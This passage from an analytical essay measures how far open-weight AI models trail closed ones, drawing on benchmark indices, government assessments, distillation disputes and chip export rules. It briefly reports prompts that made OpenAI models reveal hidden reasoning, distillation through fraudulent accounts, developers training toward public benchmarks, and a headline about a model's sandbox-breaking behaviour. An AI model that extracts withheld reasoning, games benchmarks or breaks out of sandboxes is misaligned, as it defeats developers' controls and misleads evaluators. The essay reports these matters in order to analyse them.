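where L₁ is the lag at the first date, t₁, c is the floor, and k sets how quickly the lag approaches it. Even with a floor of zero the curve never touches zero. The table compares several shapes on the day of the forecast. Both decay curves pass through DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5.2, exactly as the two-point line does.

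| Shape | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dborin's line | 0 |
| Line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2 | 1.4 months |
| Decay with a floor of zero | 2.4 months |
| Decay with a floor of two months | 2.8 months |
| No change after GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Flat average over Dborin's eighteen sets of scores | just under 5 months |
| Line through Epoch AI's index since July 2024 | 7.9 months |

The last two rows use other measures and belong to a separate argument about benchmarks. The middle rows all match the same published lag for June, but their December lags differ by two months only because the curves have different shapes. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the day itself falls between the lags given by the two-month floor and by no change. Those two lags are about half a month apart, and one observation isn't enough to choose between them.

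A constant lag deserves more weight as a forecast than its simplicity suggests. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months up to October 2025, and later at four. Someone with no theory of open models could have used either number as a forecast for December and come within a month of Raschka's figure.

The lag may also rise and fall in cycles. Cloutier and colleagues describe open models catching up with one generation of closed models just as the next moves ahead. In their average of four benchmarks, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixtral 8×7B then made progress towards GPT-4, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o moved further ahead. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, three months after OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models. A straight line fitted to the part of a cycle when the lag is shrinking will always point to parity and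 miss the widening that follows.

Choosing among these shapes takes more data than anyone had in June. Epoch AI's study of AI progress compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best on three of its four measures, and a single line fitted best on the fourth, which was built from WeirdML. But on any single measure several other curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It is even harder to tell a line from a curve in a series of lags, because each lag is the difference between two frontiers rather than a direct score, and there are only about fourteen new points in two years.

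## Choosing which benchmarks to count

When Dborin calculated the lag from eighteen series of Artificial Analysis scores, the downward trend disappeared, and the average lag stayed just under five months throughout.

### The eighteen series

For each month, Dborin recorded one lag per series and drew the lags as a box plot, in which a box covers the middle half of the values. Dborin then averaged each month's lags and fitted the almost level line to the averages.

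The average obscures large differences between series. On the Coding Index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other series the lag grew moderately. A fall of 13.5 months in one of eighteen series lowers the average by three-quarters of a month, and a rise of 0.8 months in each of the other seventeen offsets this.

The table sorts the eighteen benchmarks by subject. The percentages are weights in version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis (2026) published them on 16 June.

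| Subject | Tests in the June index | Tests already dropped from it | Composite series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), SciCode (8%) | Terminal-Bench Hard, LiveCodeBench | Coding Index |
| Conversational agents | τ³-Banking (14%) | τ²-Bench Telecom | Agentic Index |
| Mathematics | none | AIME, AIME 2025, MATH-500 | Math Index |
| Science and knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam (12%), GPQA (6%) | MMLU-Pro | none |
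| Long documents, following instructions | AA-LCR (6%) | IFBench | none |
| All subjects | | | Intelligence Index |

The eighteen series overlap, so their average contains much less independent evidence than eighteen unrelated series would provide. According to the online directory Benchmark All In One, the Coding Index was the average of Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode under version 4.0 of the index. Progress on SciCode therefore entered Dborin's average directly and through both the Coding Index and the Intelligence Index. Terminal-Bench appears in two editions, and four of the series are about mathematics.

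GDPval-AA, which tests office work such as producing documents and spreadsheets, had the largest weight in the June index, at 20%, but has no series of its own among the eighteen. Neither does AA-Omniscience, which had 12%, or the physics test CritPt, which had 6%. Eight tests that Artificial Analysis had already dropped have one each. The omission of the three probably makes the average lag too short. In September, Mozilla listed GDPval-AA as the shared benchmark with the widest gap between Claude Fable 5 and the best open model, Kimi K3.

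A different problem with the older tests is saturation, which means that the leading models all score too high for a test to separate them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the January 2026 revision of the index, reports the removal of MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. GPQA was nearly saturated by the summer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports GPQA scores of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and between 90.9% and 95.5% for three leading closed models, with margins of error of about two points. On thirty problems from a mock version of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, all of these models score between 97% and 100%.

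The measured lag can grow when open and closed models tie at the top of a benchmark. Suppose a closed model first answers every question correctly in August, and an open model does so in December. The lag is four months in December and ten months by the following June, although the two have been tied for half a year, because no open model can beat a perfect score and the matching date stays in August. A test that nobody runs any more has the same effect, since no new open model can set a record on it. Artificial Analysis has retired MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench from its active reporting.

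Dborin doesn't say whether the calculation stopped counting such series once they were saturated or retired. If it didn't, some of the moderate increases come from old tests rather than from open models falling behind. The flat line is still a good reason to doubt the December date, because a trend that held on all benchmarks would still have appeared when the benchmarks changed. It is weaker evidence that the lag was five months, or that it was constant.

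### How one component moves a whole index

The Intelligence Index could show a rapidly shrinking lag even though most of the other series didn't. Suppose that an index is a weighted average of several tests. On one test, with weight w, closed models gain g points a month and open models trail by L months, so open models are about g × L points behind. Adding up the weighted differences and dividing by the monthly gain of the whole index gives

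lag of the index ≈ Σ(w × g × L) / Σ(w × g).

The index's lag is an average of the lags on the separate tests, with each test weighted by w × g, its official weight times the rate at which closed models are improving on it. A test on which closed models are improving quickly therefore has more influence than its official weight alone would give it, and a saturated test has almost none.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose coding makes up a quarter of an index, and closed models gain four points a month on coding and half a point a month on everything else. Coding then has 73% of the influence on the index's lag. If the coding lag falls from 15 months to 1.5 and the lag on everything else rises from five months to six, the index's lag falls from 12.3 months to 2.7, even though open models have fallen further behind on three-quarters of the index by weight.

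If that fall took eighteen months, a straight line through it would reach zero five months later. But the index would still have a lag of 1.6 months if the coding lag were zero and the other lag were still six months. To bring that to zero, open models would have to overtake closed ones in coding by enough to make up for their weakness elsewhere.

This is the most likely explanation for the difference between Dborin's two results. Coding tests made up 24% of the June index, and Dborin says that a large part of the total improvement was in coding. The post doesn't give the monthly gains needed to confirm it.

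The scale on which an index adds up its scores matters for the same reason. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redraws the lag chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index and gets a noticeably different curve from the one on Twitter, which "seems to weirdly collapse at the end". The post suggests that the cause may be the absence of a logistic scale in the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In the simplest version, which CAISI also uses, a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty δ with probability

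p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as one from 50% to 55%, whereas an ordinary average counts both as five points. The choice of scale can't change the lag on a single test, because the models stay in the same order, but in a composite it changes g for every component. An ordinary average gives the most influence to tests in the middle of their range, where scores move fastest. That may be why the lag on the Intelligence Index fell so sharply while the lag on Epoch AI's index did not.

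### Contamination and private test sets

All of this assumes that the scores accurately reflect the models' abilities. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include the questions of a public benchmark. A score is contaminated if it is higher because those questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. This can happen by accident if a developer doesn't filter the data thoroughly.

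Developers can also prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily raise their models' scores on a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic its tasks. This practice may teach the model something useful, but it tends to raise the test score more than it raises ability on unfamiliar work. Finally, developers choose which results to publish, and have little reason to publish the bad ones.

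Benchmark makers keep the questions or answers in a private test set from the public so that developers cannot train on them. Artificial Analysis said it added more private sets to its index in September 2026 partly to prevent gaming. Keeping a set private is difficult because anyone who tests a closed model must send the questions to servers that the model's owner usually controls. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the abstract reasoning tests ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, calls its test set "semi-private" because commercial services have received the questions.

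With an open model, the tester can avoid the developer by downloading the weights or paying an independent host that promises not to keep data. But an independent host may run the model badly. A small software fault can lower the scores without producing an obvious error.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

*How far behind are open models?*, from mid-2026, compares the two kinds of test most directly, using about 110 data points from nine public and eight private benchmarks. The best open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the closed frontier on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

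For most benchmarks, the study sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open model does. Each of these gaps is one data point, dated to the open model's release. If the same two models are the first to cross several thresholds of one benchmark, the pair counts once. The estimates come from two smoothed curves, one through the public points and one through the private points.

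The method works only if each benchmark has tested the models that would have crossed each threshold first, and few benchmarks have tested them all. The authors therefore had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, assess whether the models recorded at each threshold would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had covered every relevant model. Claude rejected a point if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. The authors reviewed the decisions and overruled some, always to accept a point that Claude had rejected. They published Claude's reasons with the data and code. Claude also wrote nearly all of the code and the audit of where the scores came from, so an outside check would be more useful here than usual.

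These lags don't measure quite the same thing as Dborin's. An open model that improves a great deal crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models usually crossed the lower ones earlier. In the discussion below the study, one author considered a hypothetical score of 40% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. That score would add a lag of about five months, measured from closed models of November 2025, and another of eight or nine months, measured from an older closed model. Dborin's method would record only the five-month lag. The thresholds therefore give longer lags than Dborin's method on both public and private tests. The difference is probably larger on private tests, because their owners test fewer open models, so scores rise more from one tested model to the next.

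Slow testing may also have left the private results out of date. A commenter noted that the newest open model with an official ARC-AGI-2 score was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and that METR had not tested a Chinese model since Kimi K2 in November 2025. The author replied that DeepSeek V4 Pro had shortened the lag less than expected so far, and that new scores could change the result.

The study discusses several other possible errors:

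- The winner's curse may favour closed models and lengthen the lag.
- WeirdML, METR and FrontierMath use independent hosts for Chinese models in order to protect their questions. If those hosts degrade the models, the private lag is too long.
- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC-AGI questions have passed through the closed developers' own services. Either could raise closed scores and lengthen the lag.
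- Developers or other outside contributors supplied many of the older public scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open model that was first across a threshold has a score of this kind.

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each supply two of the eight private benchmarks, so half of the private group may exaggerate the lag. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tasks don't have this defect, and on each of them a single organisation ran every model. The known errors mostly make the private lag too long, so 8 to 10 months is probably a high estimate. But nothing suggests that they explain the whole difference of about four months between the two groups.

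The trend may matter more than the level. The public and private groups share no benchmarks, but both reach a low point in January 2025 and rise afterwards. A line that starts at DeepSeek V3 slopes down on the Intelligence Index, while one that starts at R1, released less than four weeks later, slopes up on these seventeen benchmarks.

The authors also divided the benchmarks by subject. Reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the study cannot separate the effect of subject from that of privacy. Counting only Chinese open models made very little difference after July 2024.

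### Estimates from Epoch AI, Mozilla and SemiAnalysis

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, which is close to the study's figure for public tests. That makes sense, because a model needs enough public benchmark results to get a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

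Epoch AI's narrower tests give longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* page lists a study from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on cybersecurity. In a September test using 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about 7 months. Few developers are likely to have trained for furniture assembly, so this result is some evidence that the lag is longer on tasks that developers haven't targeted. But it is only one benchmark, and it depends on vision, in which open models may simply be weaker.

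Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from trends fitted to METR's task lengths. METR keeps its tasks private, so by the reasoning above the lag should be longer, and a direct comparison does show a longer one. The commenter on the seventeen-benchmark study reported that Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Kimi K2 was therefore more than eight months behind when its November version came out. Mozilla describes its own calculation as a simplified reproduction. With so few open models tested, a fitted lag for 2026 relies heavily on assuming that open models kept to their earlier trend.

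Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to using one set of benchmarks for all years. In their view, a benchmark belongs to the period in which it was useful, before models saturated it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose different tests for each:

| Era | Tests include | First closed model and the open model that caught up | Time taken |
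|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1-405B | about twice as long as in the next era |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-Banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

Within each era, Doubleword sets the best result on each test to 100, scales the other models' results to match, and averages the tests with equal weight. It concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era.

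This is a forward-looking lag with only one value per era, and that value depends on which closed model opens the era. Cloutier and colleagues start the latest era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag falls from 8.5 months to six, much less than a halving.

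The division into eras avoids problems with saturated tests and with old models that fail everything. But as with any forward-looking lag, the lag for a new era can't be measured until an open model has caught up.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The 2.2-month gap on yaroslavvb's chart agrees with DeepSeek's results.

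CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and gave equal weight to five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the open model on its own rented servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check the setup, so a badly configured independent host can't explain the eight-month gap.

| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
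|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | yes | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 34 points behind on the private one. Contamination alone may not explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same two scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Either both models had practised on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Verified, or that benchmark no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. Nor does DeepSeek V4 Pro do well on every public test, since it is 39 points behind on the hacking puzzles,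 which are also public. DeepSeek's report omits all of the last three tests in the table.

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both less than three months old. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many organisations have tested it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared it with closed models only on cybersecurity, using short tasks and "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. All the lags below are measured to 16 June 2026.

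| Measure | Closed model matched by GLM-5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, from CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, from UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4.4 months |
| All subjects, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cybersecurity ranges, from UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 7 months |
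| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

The longest lag is twice the shortest, even though the model and the date are the same throughout. The ranges require a model to sustain a long attack, and GLM-5.2 was further behind on them than on short tasks from the same field. If closed models keep their lead mainly on long tasks, a benchmark made of short questions will miss much of that lead.

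The measures also moved in opposite directions. Between DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 in June, the lag rose from 2.2 months to 3.4 on the Intelligence Index but fell from eight months to six in CAISI's assessments. CAISI's benchmark table for July no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, so some of the fall may come from the change in tests.

CAISI's method also has weaknesses. To measure the most the closed models could do, it ran them with some safeguards switched off, a form customers can't buy. This could lengthen the measured lag in cybersecurity, where the safeguards would block some of the work. CAISI also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. When the leading models are two or three points apart on a test, the wording of the prompt can affect the scores more than the difference in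 ability between the models.

Kimi K3, a later open model, shows how far apart two measures can be. It was less than two months behind on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in July. In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert this result into a lag in months.

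### The case for public tests

Private tests are better protected against contamination, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Nobody outside CAISI can examine PortBench for faulty tasks or repeat the measurement, as they could with a public benchmark. CAISI itself relied on public tests to confirm that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, because those were the only tests for which it had the developer's scores.

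Public tests also cover more models and cover them sooner. The private benchmarks in the seventeen-benchmark study depended on a few organisations that had not yet tested some of the newest open models, which is a serious handicap for a forecast about the next six months. And a private test can favour one side, as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath shows.

If a public benchmark's tasks resemble the work customers want, training for it may make a model better at that work as well as raise its score. This is more plausible for repairing software than for answering multiple-choice questions.

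The seventeen-benchmark study concludes that public tests understate the lag by almost half but are still useful, since public and private tests show the same trend. A forecast of parity, however, needs the right level as well as the right trend. If private tests continue to show a lag four months longer than public ones, open models will still be four months behind on private tests when the trend line for the public-test lag reaches zero. Most of Dborin's eighteen series come from public tests, so his average lag of just under five months is probably too low.

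The study's authors suspect that the lag in real work is even longer. Developers train on tasks that are easy to check automatically, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, public or private. Closed laboratories also have more business customers and learn from what those customers do. The authors call this speculation, and there is little hard evidence for it. Cloutier and colleagues offer a supporting anecdote. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

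## Checking the trend against what drives it

Dborin's line reaches zero only if whatever shortened the lag before June 2026 kept shortening it at the same rate until December. Open developers' access to closed models' answers and to American chips, two of the main influences on the lag, worsened during those months. Another influence shortens the lag on a chart without improving any open model.

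### Training on closed models' outputs

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model can pick up in weeks what a rival spent months developing, so the lag shrinks. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

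Nobody has converted these counts into months of lag. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by one of the developers of the open model Olmo 3, carefully assesses the effect of the February campaigns. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training. A comparable Olmo 3 dataset has 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. The article concludes that distillation is not a crucial factor for the Chinese labs, partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful and failed attempts at tasks. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts uses most of the computing power.

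Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, take the opposite view. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and says it significantly shortens their development time. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in the Chinese industry, and some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although Anthropic released it after the first versions of both. They also name Claude Fable 5 as a significant source for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable's release, and US export controls cut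 off Fable's customers for part of that time, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers for late adjustments but hardly for most of the training. Moonshot itself credits changes to the model's architecture.

OpenAI's complaint has a similar problem. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign began on 1 July and intensified later that month, and OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. Users had written prompts that made the models reveal reasoning OpenAI normally hides. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so much of this material arrived too late for it, though not for K3.1 Pro in October.

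Defenders of distillation reply that it is ordinary competition. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares it to reverse engineering, which American courts allowed in cases brought by Sega and Sony because the defendants wanted a product's function, not its protected expression. Anthropic itself says that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and that labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The legal research group LawAI quotes the White House official Michael Kratsios, who called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. These points support the technique more than the use of fake accounts, which broke Anthropic's terms of service whatever copyright law allows.

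Whether closed labs can stop the practice matters more for the forecast. In July, Uren doubted that the US government could do much. Resellers known as transfer stations gave Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price, and some sold logs of the conversations to model developers. By late November, the labs' improved safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot, according to people familiar with the Chinese companies who were quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The market adapted, as Uren expected, but it seems to have lost time doing so.

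Distillation is also limited by access, since nobody can distil a model before they can use it. A distilled model can still overtake the one it was distilled from. Interconnects gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. According to the article, Chinese models could pass the American frontier this way but are unlikely to.

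### Published methods and cheaper training

Open developers also read research papers and study how rivals' products behave. Cloutier and colleagues think that no advance stays secret forever and that the only question is how long copying takes. However, a reader commenting on the Interconnects article observed that Chinese developers tend to explain their approaches in public, so Anthropic can use them too. Both frontiers can advance when a method is published, but only the owner's does while it stays secret. Shared knowledge therefore shortens the lag only while open developers learn closed labs' methods faster than those labs find new ones.

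In the second half of 2026, the leading Chinese labs improved their models without training new ones from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training on text. The extra training was mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

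Z.ai reported its own figure, but there is independent evidence for Moonshot's. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two Kimi models on Artificial Analysis's tests and finds much larger gains on long coding and office tasks than on physics or general knowledge. This suggests that post-training can shorten the lag quickly in some subjects and leave it almost unchanged in others. Closed labs can also use post-training, usually with more computing power.

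The three agencies call DeepSeek's often quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

### Computing power and export limits

A shortage of computing power lengthens the lag, because a developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and trains smaller models or trains more slowly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. In early June 2026, *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, described China's deficit as large and growing.

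In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that sellers needed a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even to their offices abroad. Until November, Chinese labs could get round this rule by renting chips in other firms' data centres. Many did so, especially in South-east Asia, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* explains.

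BIS (2026) issued a rule restricting this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Operators that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

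The US curbs may affect some labs more than others. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. One person told Reuters that GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba had also warned of delays.

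The lag grows until an open model sets a new record, so longer gaps between releases raise the average lag. If Moonshot set every open record and each new model started equally far behind the closed frontier, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag. Other developers' releases would reduce that increase, and the estimates of delay come from anonymous sources. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap with American models to widen in the near term.

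The rule took effect two weeks before 3 December, too late to explain much of the lag on that date. Most of its impact will come in 2027, which Triolo calls a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### Closed models held back from the public

Each week that a closed lab holds back a matching model shortens the lag by a week. In spring 2026, 63 days passed between Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

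By November that delay had disappeared. Anthropic launched the two models on the same day, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Withholding therefore shortened the general lag less in November than in spring.

It still affects particular subjects. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Older models answer instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. For users without access to Mythos, an open model only has to beat Opus 4.8 on those security tasks to be more useful than Anthropic's public service. The restriction has eased a little,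 since Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

Labs announce that they are withholding models, so the evidence that they do it is strong. The total effect on the lag is harder to estimate because some models stay inside the company. Interconnects notes that frontier labs use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell. Such a model keeps the measured lag short while it is private, then helps lengthen it when the models it trained are released.

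### Delayed and filtered open releases

Open developers also hold models back, which lengthens the lag. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about 12 days before it published the weights, during which no other host could offer the model. Safety checks can cause longer waits. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open model indefinitely to run more tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*.

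Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro deliberately worse at hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, which was better than Kimi K3 but below the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures.

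The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this allows an open model to match the best closed one but not pass it. The policy hardly affects Dborin's chart, because the Intelligence Index has no separate cybersecurity category. On a chart of hacking ability, however, it would keep the lag longer than the shortest one Moonshot's engineers could achieve.

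The Chinese government may add restrictions of its own. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, along with limits on tools that help find software flaws. If officials applied such rules to published weights, Chinese labs would have to filter more or keep some models closed.

### Why companies publish weights

The open frontier advances only if a company gives away a model that was expensive to build. Analysts told TechTarget in 2025 that open licences could help Moonshot win developers and business customers around the world. One compared Moonshot's low prices to dumping, or selling abroad below cost to capture a market. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Китайська Moonshot AI оновила відкрито-ресурсну модель, конкуруючи з DeepSeek*, relaying Reuters, said that open releases display a company's technology and may help China resist American restrictions. Moonshot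 itself argued in October that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software.

These benefits have to outweigh lost sales, because free weights let other hosts compete with the developer's own service. Moonshot set K3.1 Pro's prices a third below those of Kimi K3. If chips become scarcer and training more expensive, a lab like Moonshot will have more reason to keep its best model's weights private.

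Nvidia and Amazon have a steadier motive. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both can profit when customers run a model that is free to download. Amazon's interests are divided, though, because it is also a large investor in Anthropic. Meta became known for its downloadable Llama models, but by October 2026 it was charging as much for access to its new Muse Wonder as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. Charging for access gives a company less reason to publish weights. All of this is inferred from what the companies sell, which is weaker evidence than a release schedule or a published rule. A change of strategy at a single company could advance or delay the open frontier by months.

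### Which causes could bring the lag to zero

Distillation and copied methods depend on something a closed lab has already built. They can keep the lag down to a few months, and several quick copies in a row can make it look as if the lag is shrinking toward zero. But by Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so a developer that mainly follows them has little time to catch up before the next release.

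To reach parity, an open developer must make its own advances and have the computing power to exploit them. Moonshot and Z.ai appear to have made some advances, but the November rule makes it harder for them to get the computing power. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta don't face the same export limits, so a large American company could end the lag abruptly by publishing a frontier model. Dborin's line gave no information about that possibility, because Chinese models had set the recent open records. Closed labs could also bring the public lag to zero by withholding new models for long enough, but Anthropic released a new one in November.

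Anthropic had been complaining about distillation since February, and by June CNAS had described the growing shortage of chips. Both were reasons to expect the lag to stop falling before it reached zero, although few people could have predicted the November rule. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 affected Dborin's date most directly. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November but still had not done so by 3 December.

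## When the index changes before the date arrives

On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By 27 October, Artificial Analysis had replaced that version with version 5, on which the same model scored 46, twelve points behind Opus 5.5. The title of Dborin's post doesn't name an index or version, so it doesn't settle which result should count.

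### From version 4.3 to version 5

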